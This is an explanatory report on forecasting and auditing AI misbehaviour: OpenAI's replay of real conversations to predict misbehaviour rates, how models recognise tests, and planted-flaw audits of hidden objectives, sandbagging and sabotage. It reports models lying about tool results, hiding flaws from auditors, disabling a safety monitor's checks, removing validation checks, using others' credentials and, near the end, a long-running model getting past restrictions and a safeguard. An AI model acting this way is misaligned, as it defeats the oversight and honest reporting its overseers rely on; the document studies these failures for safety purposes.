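EvalDetectBench lets test authors check whether such efforts work. It accepts any evaluation compatible with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing software. A tester runs a new evaluation on a model, mixes the transcripts with transcripts of real use and asks the model which are which. The software reports how recognisable each evaluation is, so the tester can change the scenario and measure again. A score near 0.5 would mean the model can't tell the new evaluation from real use, at least when asked those questions.

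The real transcripts should come from the same family of models as the one under test. Otherwise the model may be responding to another model's style. When such transcripts aren't available, the software applies a small statistical correction. It groups the real transcripts by the family that wrote them and by whether they are chats or agents' work. It then rescales each group's scores to match those of the model's own family, and blends 10% of the rescaled score with 90% of the original. Corrected scores came closer to those from transcripts of the right family. Li and colleagues also tried replacing up to the last nine messages of a conversation with text from the model under test, but the original writer's style still affected the verdict about as much as before. This problem also affects tests that replay real conversations.

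Reporting runs in which the model mentions a test separately from the rest preserves more information than discarding them. In Hsu and Arnesen's study, discarding them would have left between 16% and 43% of each model's runs. The remaining runs would probably not be a fair sample, because they would include more of the scenarios that looked natural, and the model could still have recognised some tests without saying so. Separate reporting also avoids presenting these remaining runs as a measurement of real behaviour.

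Telling the agent the purpose of the test isn't a good solution either. It raised success in the study, but it also tells the agent that it should respect warnings, a hint that ordinary users don't give. A more promising approach is to look at what purpose models infer and then redesign the scenario. If many models mistake a warning for an attack, the test designer can move it to where a real warning would appear, such as the output of the tool the agent is about to use, and check whether models make fewer wrong guesses and the gap between test and production behaviour shrinks.

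## Can misbehaviour rates be forecast by replaying real conversations?

Test designers can avoid many artificial clues by starting from real conversations with an earlier model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use a method they call deployment simulation. They take the opening of such a conversation, discard the old model's reply and have an unreleased model write a new one. They use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release. The openings are a random sample of real traffic, so ordinary and provoking requests appear in roughly their real proportions and the result needs no reweighting.

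### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, and call this opening a prefix. It may already contain several exchanges.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix, in an environment that resembles the live product.
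3. An automated audit of the replies looks for kinds of misbehaviour that the researchers don't yet track.
4. The researchers add any important new kinds to their list, fix a grading instruction for each kind and count how often it occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, they apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

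Let X be the new model, Y the old one and D_Y the distribution of prefixes from Y's conversations. X → Y means that X replies to prefixes drawn from D_Y, so the arrow runs from the model that writes the reply to the source of the prefix. For each kind of misbehaviour c, there are two rates to compare:

r_c(X → Y) = the simulated rate, which is the forecast

r_c(X) = the realised rate, once people use X

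To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4 from its predecessor's conversations, for example, the researchers measured r_c(5.4 → 5.2) and later compared it with r_c(5.4).

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the graders' mistakes. If a grader misses half the bad replies in both settings, both measured rates are half the true rates, and the forecast still looks accurate. A close match is evidence that the replay resembled real use, but it doesn't establish that either rate is correct.

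### What OpenAI tried to predict

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

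The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay more realistic, registered revised forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the outcomes on 21 April. The main analysis uses the revised forecasts, which came after the release but could not have been adjusted to fit the results.

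A forecast is only worth the effort if it beats something simpler. One baseline was to assume that every rate would stay where it had been for the previous model. The other was a set of challenging prompts, real user requests that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already uses in its system cards. These prompts cover nine of the 11 kinds of disallowed content. They were chosen for being difficult, so their failure rates are far higher than those in real use. To convert them, the researchers fitted a line for each kind of content, using the three earlier models:

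log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on challenging prompts) + β

Three models are very few for estimating both α and β, so a single unusual model could tilt the line a good deal.

### Predicting whether misbehaviour would rise or fall

The simulation was best at predicting the direction of large changes. When a real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour. On the nine kinds that the challenging prompts also cover, it was correct in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts.

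The summary at the top of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* includes the 92% figure but not the fact that it applies only to large changes. In a forum post about their work, Williams and colleagues attribute the figure to GPT-5.4, but the 13 cases in their paper come from three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4, the one model with blinded forecasts. The simulation was right in all four of those cases, and the challenging prompts were right in two.

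Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had produced any on those prompts, so their rates tied at zero, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. The simulation's only miss was on sexual content. Both the simulation and the challenging prompts predicted that it would become rarer with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies.

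For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, according to the paper's figures, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases and the challenging prompts did so in 9 of 14, so neither was much better than a coin toss. Small changes matter less, but a developer doesn't know before release which changes will be large, so the 92% is not the chance that any given forecast of a rise or fall is correct.

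### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports 60 forecasts, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour for each of three models. The simulated and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

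A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others. Any method that reflects which kinds are common will score well, and the old model's rates already contain most of that information. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from excellent to useless, as these examples show (all per 100,000 replies):

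| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result, more than tripled. The simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%, and OpenAI would have had good reason to act on that forecast. But the simulation also predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would halve, and that rate rose.

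To compare the methods formally, the researchers scored each forecast p against the number of bad replies, K, in a sample of N:

loss = −(1/N) × [K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lower when the forecast gave the actual count a higher probability. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would have a lower average loss than a forecast that assumes nothing changes. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, about as many as we would expect if the two methods were equally good.

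The old rates were hard to beat partly because many behaviours changed little between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The simulation was off by a smaller factor than the old rates for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 that changed less. The loss also gives more weight to common behaviours. Relative to the old rates, the simulation's bad forecast for fabricated facts increased its loss slightly more than its good forecast for lying about tools reduced it. Calculator hacking then added over half as much again, but the old rates would have done slightly better even without it.

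The simulation did better in the comparison with challenging prompts. Its loss was lower for six of nine kinds of content and lower on average (p = 0.047). Much of the advantage came from two kinds. For instance, GPT-5.4 never helped with non-violent crime on the challenging prompts, and from this the fitted line gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4.

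Williams and colleagues say that this last result should not count as confirmation, because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. This mistake made the assumption of no change look worse than it was, and correcting it removed the simulation's apparent but not significant advantage. To their credit, they published the results from before and after both corrections.

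### Where the errors came from

The forecast was least accurate for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

A forecast can fail because the replay differs from the live product or because people's conversations have changed. The researchers separated the two by having GPT-5.4 also reply to prefixes from its own real conversations. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

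r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

In the first bracket, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so any difference must come from the replay environment or chance. In the second bracket, the model and the environment are the same, and only the prefixes differ. The two errors can cancel. If the environment halved a rate and the older prefixes doubled it, the forecast would be exactly right despite both errors.

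The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the live product, which they have since corrected. If they are right, later forecasts should avoid many of the worst errors, because fixing software is easier than predicting what users will ask.

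This split requires real conversations with the new model, so it is only possible after release. Before release, a developer can still replay the old model on its own conversations and compare the result with its known rate. Replaying GPT-5.2 gave 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, compared with a real rate of 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5. A developer who assumed that the replay underestimated both models by the same proportion would have raised that forecast to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. For non-violent crime, however, the same correction would have made a nearly perfect forecast worse, lowering it from 12.0 to about 8.

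The age of the conversations also matters. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. OpenAI changed its system prompts and other settings during those weeks, so changes in what users asked may explain only part of this variation. The researchers sampled from long periods, which smooths out seasonal changes, but they now think the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

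### What a single replayed reply leaves out

Each replay ends after one reply, so it doesn't show how a real user would react if the new model answered differently from the old one. The user might be satisfied, argue or ask for something worse. Some harms also develop gradually. A model that encourages emotional dependence may influence a user over dozens of replies, but in a replay the old model wrote all the earlier ones.

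The error split gives an idea of how much this mattered for GPT-5.4. The prefixes from its own conversations already reflect how users responded to its earlier replies, and using GPT-5.2's prefixes instead changed the rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of a similar product. If OpenAI let a new model make purchases, for example, old conversations would contain few situations in which it could misuse that ability. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method works after such changes.

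The ChatGPT forecasts also exclude several kinds of use, including enterprise accounts, the API, Codex and conversations with file attachments. Replaying more of the included conversations cannot reveal a failure that depends on the contents of an uploaded file, such as a contract.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to work for behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting for this, as in importance sampling. This would not help with failures that only a new feature makes possible.

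### Finding failures that nobody has listed

Calculator hacking is also the only real test of the audit in the third step. It first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four deployments. When they later ran the audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. This is encouraging, but it is only one success, and the misbehaviour was fairly common.

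For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that no undetected kind had occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. A kind that occurred at that rate would be expected to appear 20 times in the sample, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The researchers allowed for up to ten unknown kinds, which raises the total chance of missing one to 5%. But the calculation assumes that the audit notices every new kind that appears at least ten times, and one past success is weak evidence for that.

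OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a test of how well a monitor of coding agents recognises unfamiliar failures. The monitor rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and staff mainly review cases rated 3 or 4. OpenAI removed the description of one kind of misbehaviour at a time from the monitor's instructions and had it grade known examples of that kind again. Of the cases previously rated 3, 95% still got at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3. The monitor would therefore have flagged many serious failures of a new kind but rated them too low to reach the staff who review the worst cases. OpenAI was developing further checks for unusual cases with lower ratings.

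### Does the model recognise a replay?

Replayed conversations look much less like tests than traditional evaluations do. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from real use or an evaluation. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. In its reasoning, it mostly cited obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations it mistook for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

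GPT-5.2's written reasoning followed the same pattern. It reasoned about oversight in 0.12% of cases in real conversations, compared with 62% to 76% in alignment evaluations. It reasoned explicitly about an alignment test in 0.018% of cases in real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in the evaluations. In replays, all the measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

These replays used GPT-5.2's own conversations. In an actual forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a new model might notice the difference in style. GPT-5.2 is also several generations old, and its successors may recognise replays more often, so OpenAI would need to repeat the measurement with each release.

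It may be impossible to remove all artificial clues, since real work contains some of them. According to a reply in the forum discussion with Williams and colleagues, models can remark on being evaluated when they encounter tool errors or files that change unexpectedly, in real use as well as in simulation. A replay without such errors could make a model less suspicious than it is in practice.

### Replaying an agent's work

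An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result can depend on files, websites or services that have changed since the original session. Recreating their original state is often impractical. Connecting an unreleased agent to live systems would be dangerous because it might leak data or delete files during the test.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They worked with about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4, and had GPT-5.5 take over from the last user message. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

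- It could see the original session, so it could repeat the real response when the new agent made the same call, including any error.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and could run commands on it that needed no outside connection.
- It could search a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

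To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four kinds of help, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. GPT-5.4 easily spotted the simulations made without help, so the improvement is not just due to a weak judge. But GPT-5.4 had written the simulated responses itself, and a more capable model may notice flaws that it overlooks. The sample was also limited to sessions for which OpenAI had the complete code.

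OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones, roughly within the margin of error. This is a check on the simulated environment. The paper also forecasts GPT-5.5's rates in internal use, but gives no later measurements to compare them with, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts the behaviour of a new agent.

The replays still helped show how GPT-5.5 differed from its predecessor. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though almost always at low severity. Misbehaviour of severity 3 occurred in 0.01% of cases for both models, and none reached severity 4. Staff grouped the flagged cases and traced much of the difference to particular behaviours, such as treating existing work as its own or making changes when the user had only asked a question.

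In a later post, OpenAI cautioned that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal to a model that it is in a replay, even when the task comes from real use. OpenAI therefore has to keep checking the simulations against live use and improve them as models get better at noticing such flaws.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has since used the method in its release reports but hasn't always managed the final step of checking the forecasts. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It forecast more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4, but suspected that removing identifying details from the conversations had caused false alarms, perhaps more for one model than for the other.

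By July 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, it had changed its replay software too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with what had happened. It promised to prioritise such checks. The change also makes forecasts from different reports hard to compare. In April, OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 would produce harassment in about 56 of every 100,000 replies. In July, it forecast 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but side-by-side replays found no significant difference in harassment between the two models. Most of the apparent improvement therefore probably came from the change in measurement.

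Side-by-side replays avoid this problem because both models go through the same software. OpenAI used them to forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It counted a difference as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for testing several kinds of content, so one of these differences could easily be a false alarm. The replay method had also become more accurate. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2. Most of the larger errors were for rare behaviours, where chance could explain them.

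These forecasts describe the model without OpenAI's other safeguards. If a filter blocks some bad replies, users will see fewer of them than forecast.

### Can outsiders use the method?

OpenAI made the forecasts, supplied the conversations, built the graders and judged the results. It registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, so outsiders can see when it made them, but they can't recalculate the real rates because the conversations are private. To replicate the results independently, another company would have to test the method on its own traffic, or outsiders would need a public set of conversations that resembles real use.

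The closest public substitute that OpenAI tried is WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The rates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. That is too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

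Outside testers usually can't read a model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. When the grader couldn't see it, the average forecast error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The effect probably depends on the behaviour. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the chain of thought.

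Their study, also from OpenAI, added two older models and found a less encouraging result for agents. Overall, forecast rates had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11. For six kinds of misbehaviour related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. These larger errors are understandable, because about two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

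Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. GPT-5.4 checked the replies for any misaligned behaviour, without a fixed list. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating test conversations about serious misalignment, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way. This may be because everyday chats reveal something about how models behave when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgement about when to refuse, in which case the agreement is little evidence about serious misalignment. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 might favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also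 an OpenAI model.

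## What can a clean result say about misbehaviour that tests do not trigger?

Replaying ordinary conversations can reveal only the failures that ordinary conversations set off. Some failures happen roughly at random. If a model invents a fact in one reply in 500, a tester who collects a few thousand replies will see it. Other failures occur only under particular conditions. An agent might behave well in the first hour of a task and badly in the tenth, or misuse administrator permissions that it rarely has. It might go wrong only after weeks of notes have built up in its memory, or when it believes that nobody is watching.

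The rate of a conditional failure is a product:

failure rate = P(condition) × P(failure | condition)

Suppose an agent deletes data in half of the tasks where it has administrator permissions, and one real task in 100,000 gives it those permissions. It then fails in 5 real tasks per million. If the testers never grant the permissions, even three million clean tasks give them no information about this failure. If they sampled real traffic instead, they would need about 600,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they knew the condition, five tasks with the permissions switched on would give them a 97% chance, but nobody has a complete list of the conditions that trigger misbehaviour.

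In its April 2026 risk update for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic places misaligned models on a spectrum. At one end is coherent misalignment, where one consistent set of bad aims influences most of what the model does, even if the model hides it. At the other end, a single unusual prompt occasionally brings out bad behaviour. A model's place on the spectrum depends roughly on the share of all possible inputs that set off misaligned reasoning. Anthropic argues that a larger share makes a model more dangerous, because it has more opportunities to do harm and can combine many small actions. But a larger share also gives auditors more chances to find the problem, whereas a model with a narrow trigger may behave well on nearly every input, including adversarial ones. Anthropic therefore treats its audits as better evidence against coherent misalignment than against narrow triggers,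 and relies more on monitored use by its own staff to find those triggers.

A model might also try to avoid detection by misbehaving at random, but very rarely. Anthropic tested whether its models could take a harmless action at a requested low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 could do this when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness or explained how to create one, while Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic settings without such help, every model's rate fell to zero, so these models probably can't use this strategy yet.

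### How much a clean audit should reassure

An audit, in this context, is a search for hidden flaws in a model. Suppose that before an audit there is a 5% chance that the model has a serious hidden flaw. The audit would catch half of all models with such a flaw, and it never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 models in this position, 50 have a flaw. The audit catches 25 of them, which leaves 25 flawed models among the 975 with a clean result, or 2.6%. If the audit caught 90%, only 5 flawed models would remain among 955, or 0.5%. The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule:

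P(flaw | clean result) = π(1 − c) / (π(1 − c) + 1 − π)

Here π is the prior, the probability before the audit, and c is the catch rate, the share of flawed models that the audit would catch.

False alarms make little difference to a clean result. If the audit also flagged 10% of the sound models, the share of models with a clean result that have a flaw would rise only from 2.6% to 2.8%. False alarms matter much more when the audit flags a model, because only 25 of the 120 flagged models would have a flaw.

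Repeating an audit may not help. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of having a hidden flaw. Half of such flaws show up in any fresh conversation, and the other half appear only after the model has accumulated weeks of memory. A clean audit made up of fresh conversations lowers the chance to 2.6%, but running it ten times leaves the chance at 2.6%, because each run misses the same flaws. Adding a clean result from a different audit, which also catches half of all flaws but whose misses are unrelated to the first audit's, would lower the chance to 1.3%.

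The prior probability of a flaw is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) bases its prior expectations on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and how hard it is to produce a research model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. Someone who finds these arguments weak might start at 30% instead of 5%, and a clean audit with a catch rate of 50% would lower that to 18%. The two sides could still agree on how much the audit should change their minds, since it halves the odds of a flaw whichever prior they start from.

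The catch rate is harder to agree on. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. It also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

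If a model recognises audits and behaves well during them, the catch rate for that model could be close to zero. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) concludes that finding no failures is then no longer strong evidence, and proposes also examining the model's activations. If a probe can use the activations to distinguish tests from real use, the model has information it could use to behave differently. But probes have already separated test prompts from others almost perfectly in open models, so an auditor who passed only models in which probes could not make this distinction might fail nearly every model, including those that never act on the difference.

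### Planting flaws to measure the catch rate

Nobody can count the natural flaws that audits have missed. Researchers therefore plant a flaw in a model, called a model organism, and see whether auditors can identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such exercises with human auditors. In one, by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model had a hidden objective of exploiting errors in how its training rewarded it, and further training had taught it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the objective. In the other, auditors looked for models that deliberately underperformed, and could not identify them from their inputs and outputs alone.

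AI agents can repeat an audit far more often than people can. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that an agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. According to Anthropic, one of the three it missed was passive underperformance in research, which is easy to mistake for a lack of ability.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. One of them, when told to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's checks and said it was fixed. The researchers mixed these models with two harmless ones. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions,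 and one of the researchers then had two hours to judge the five models and classified them all correctly.

The agent on its own identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, and its scores for individual transcripts almost always reflected that evidence. But all five models, including the harmless ones, behaved oddly more often than Anthropic's released models do, so when the agent averaged its scores across thousands of transcripts, the other two saboteurs looked no worse than the harmless models. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. An audit's catch rate therefore depends on how people read the results as well as on which tests are run.

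AuditBench provides much more data, from 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, in four versions each. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model then received weaker training against confessing and the other received stronger training. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour in each attempt, which succeeded if any guess was right.

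The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text. Success also depended on how the target had been trained. Averaged across the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, and in 22.2% on models that had learned from examples and received the stronger training. On this second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

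Some tools made the agent worse. One altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

Auditors can look for the condition that triggers a failure rather than for the failure itself, as one of the planted behaviours shows. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. An agent that could only chat with the model rarely claimed to be one. Another tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, and many of the users it invented said they worked at Anthropic. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

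In its most recent exercise, described in the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic audited a model trained to put flaws into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. The audit missed this behaviour, but the company's monitoring caught it, and another of its tools flagged the training data. Anthropic says the model would have done no harm in current internal use because nothing in that use triggered the behaviour, but a new tool or new agent software could trigger it. Anthropic describes all its earlier exercises as successes, although the agent found only 7 of 10 behaviours in one of them.

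The formula converts these results into what a clean audit would leave of a 5% suspicion:

| Exercise | Auditor | Success rate | Probability of a flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Teams of people | 3 of 4 | 1.3% |
| *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* | Agent | 7 of 10 | 1.6% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, easiest models | Agent | 51.3% | 2.5% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Agent | 1 of 3 | 3.4% |
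| Sheshadri and colleagues, hardest models | Agent | 22.2% | 3.9% |
| Anthropic, memory exercise | Anthropic's audit | 0 of 1 | 5.0% |

Most of these catch rates are very uncertain. A result of 3 out of 4 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from 19% to 99%, and all four teams examined the same model. The researcher and agent together caught all three saboteurs. A 100% catch rate would make the remaining probability of a flaw zero, but 3 out of 3 is also compatible with a catch rate as low as 37%, which would leave 3.2%. AuditBench has far more attempts, but every model had a planted behaviour and the agent's task was to name it. The results therefore don't show how often the agent would have declared a flawed model sound, or wrongly flagged a sound one.

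### Are planted flaws easier to find than natural ones?

There are good reasons to think that planted flaws are easier to find than flaws that arise on their own. Researchers usually plant a flaw with a short burst of training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small, readable part of the model's internal representations. A flaw that developed gradually over months of training might be more diffuse. Some auditing techniques may also work because of how the flaw was planted. For example, having the model continue plain text worked especially well on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, which are plain text. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that some of the techniques that made their saboteur models state their aims would fail on a model that had become a saboteur on its own. They had not trained their models to hide anything, and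 auditors in all these exercises had a strong reason to expect a flaw.

On the other hand, some planted flaws may be harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, which a natural flaw need not involve. Anthropic points out that misalignment left over from a model's earliest training might never have appeared during later training. The model would then not have been trained to hide the misalignment, which might be obvious once something triggered it. The harmless models in the sabotage exercise also behaved worse than released models, which made the saboteurs harder to spot. Treutlein and colleagues say that their agent would have caught all three saboteurs on its own if they had been compared with the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

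Flaws that arise as a side effect of training resemble natural ones more closely. In an earlier Anthropic exercise, researchers used realistic variants of the company's training process to make four versions of Claude Sonnet 4 subtly misaligned. The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than the corresponding baseline models, and a brief manual review found highly concerning deception in all of them. The review also found milder problems in all four baseline models, so the audit had to distinguish degrees of bad behaviour, as it often would in practice.

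Since nobody knows which kind of planted flaw best resembles a natural one, Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on models trained in many different ways. A developer using the formula could similarly report its result for both a low and a high catch rate, which would be reasonable given the same uncertainty.

### What AI auditors find in released models

OpenAI's auditor agents, which adapt each attempt to the model's last response, look for flaws that nobody planted. OpenAI uses them for failures that may be too rare to appear in routine traffic, that depend on conditions its existing tests don't cover, or that would do too much damage if they first appeared in real use. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, trying to cross the boundaries of their test environment to recover lost data, and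 inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then rerun the same situations with its safeguards switched on to see whether they would detect and contain the failure.

Such a search doesn't produce a misbehaviour rate. If an auditor tries 1,000 scenarios and 20 of them end badly, the 2% depends on the auditor's choices as much as on the model. With a larger budget, the auditor might spend longer on the most promising scenarios and reach 10% with the same model. Importance sampling cannot correct for this because it requires knowing how often real users would create the auditor's scenarios, which nobody knows. Treutlein and colleagues say that their auditing scores are useful for comparing models but have no meaning as absolute values.

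Estimating how often a model misbehaves in real use requires knowing how often the triggering condition occurs and how often the model misbehaves when it does. Suppose an auditor finds that a model invents records when the original file is missing and the user is in a hurry. Testers can run that situation a few hundred times and might find that the model invents records in 40% of runs. They can then search logs of real use for the same condition. If it occurs in one task in 50,000, the model would invent records under this condition in about 0.8 tasks per 100,000. The estimate depends on recognising the condition in the logs, and it covers only the condition that the auditor found.

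The starting instructions also influence the results. AuditBench tests Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor, with its default instructions, many of which concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage. Agents that could read Petri's summaries found one planted behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for agents without the summaries. But they found another, a strong concern for animal welfare, in only 37 attempts, compared with 60. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and half of them spent their questions on ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

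Case studies have the same limits as evidence about rates. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe four failures of AI agents in high-stakes simulations, including covert changes to code and help with fraud.

### OpenAI's long-running model

The long-running model whose failures OpenAI's tests had missed was unusually persistent. It had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

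In one case described by OpenAI, staff told the model to share the results of an experiment only on Slack. The model instead followed the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on, which were to post results on a public website. Restrictions should have prevented this, but the model found a way past them after about an hour. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the same problem, and kept trying after a safeguard blocked its first attempt.

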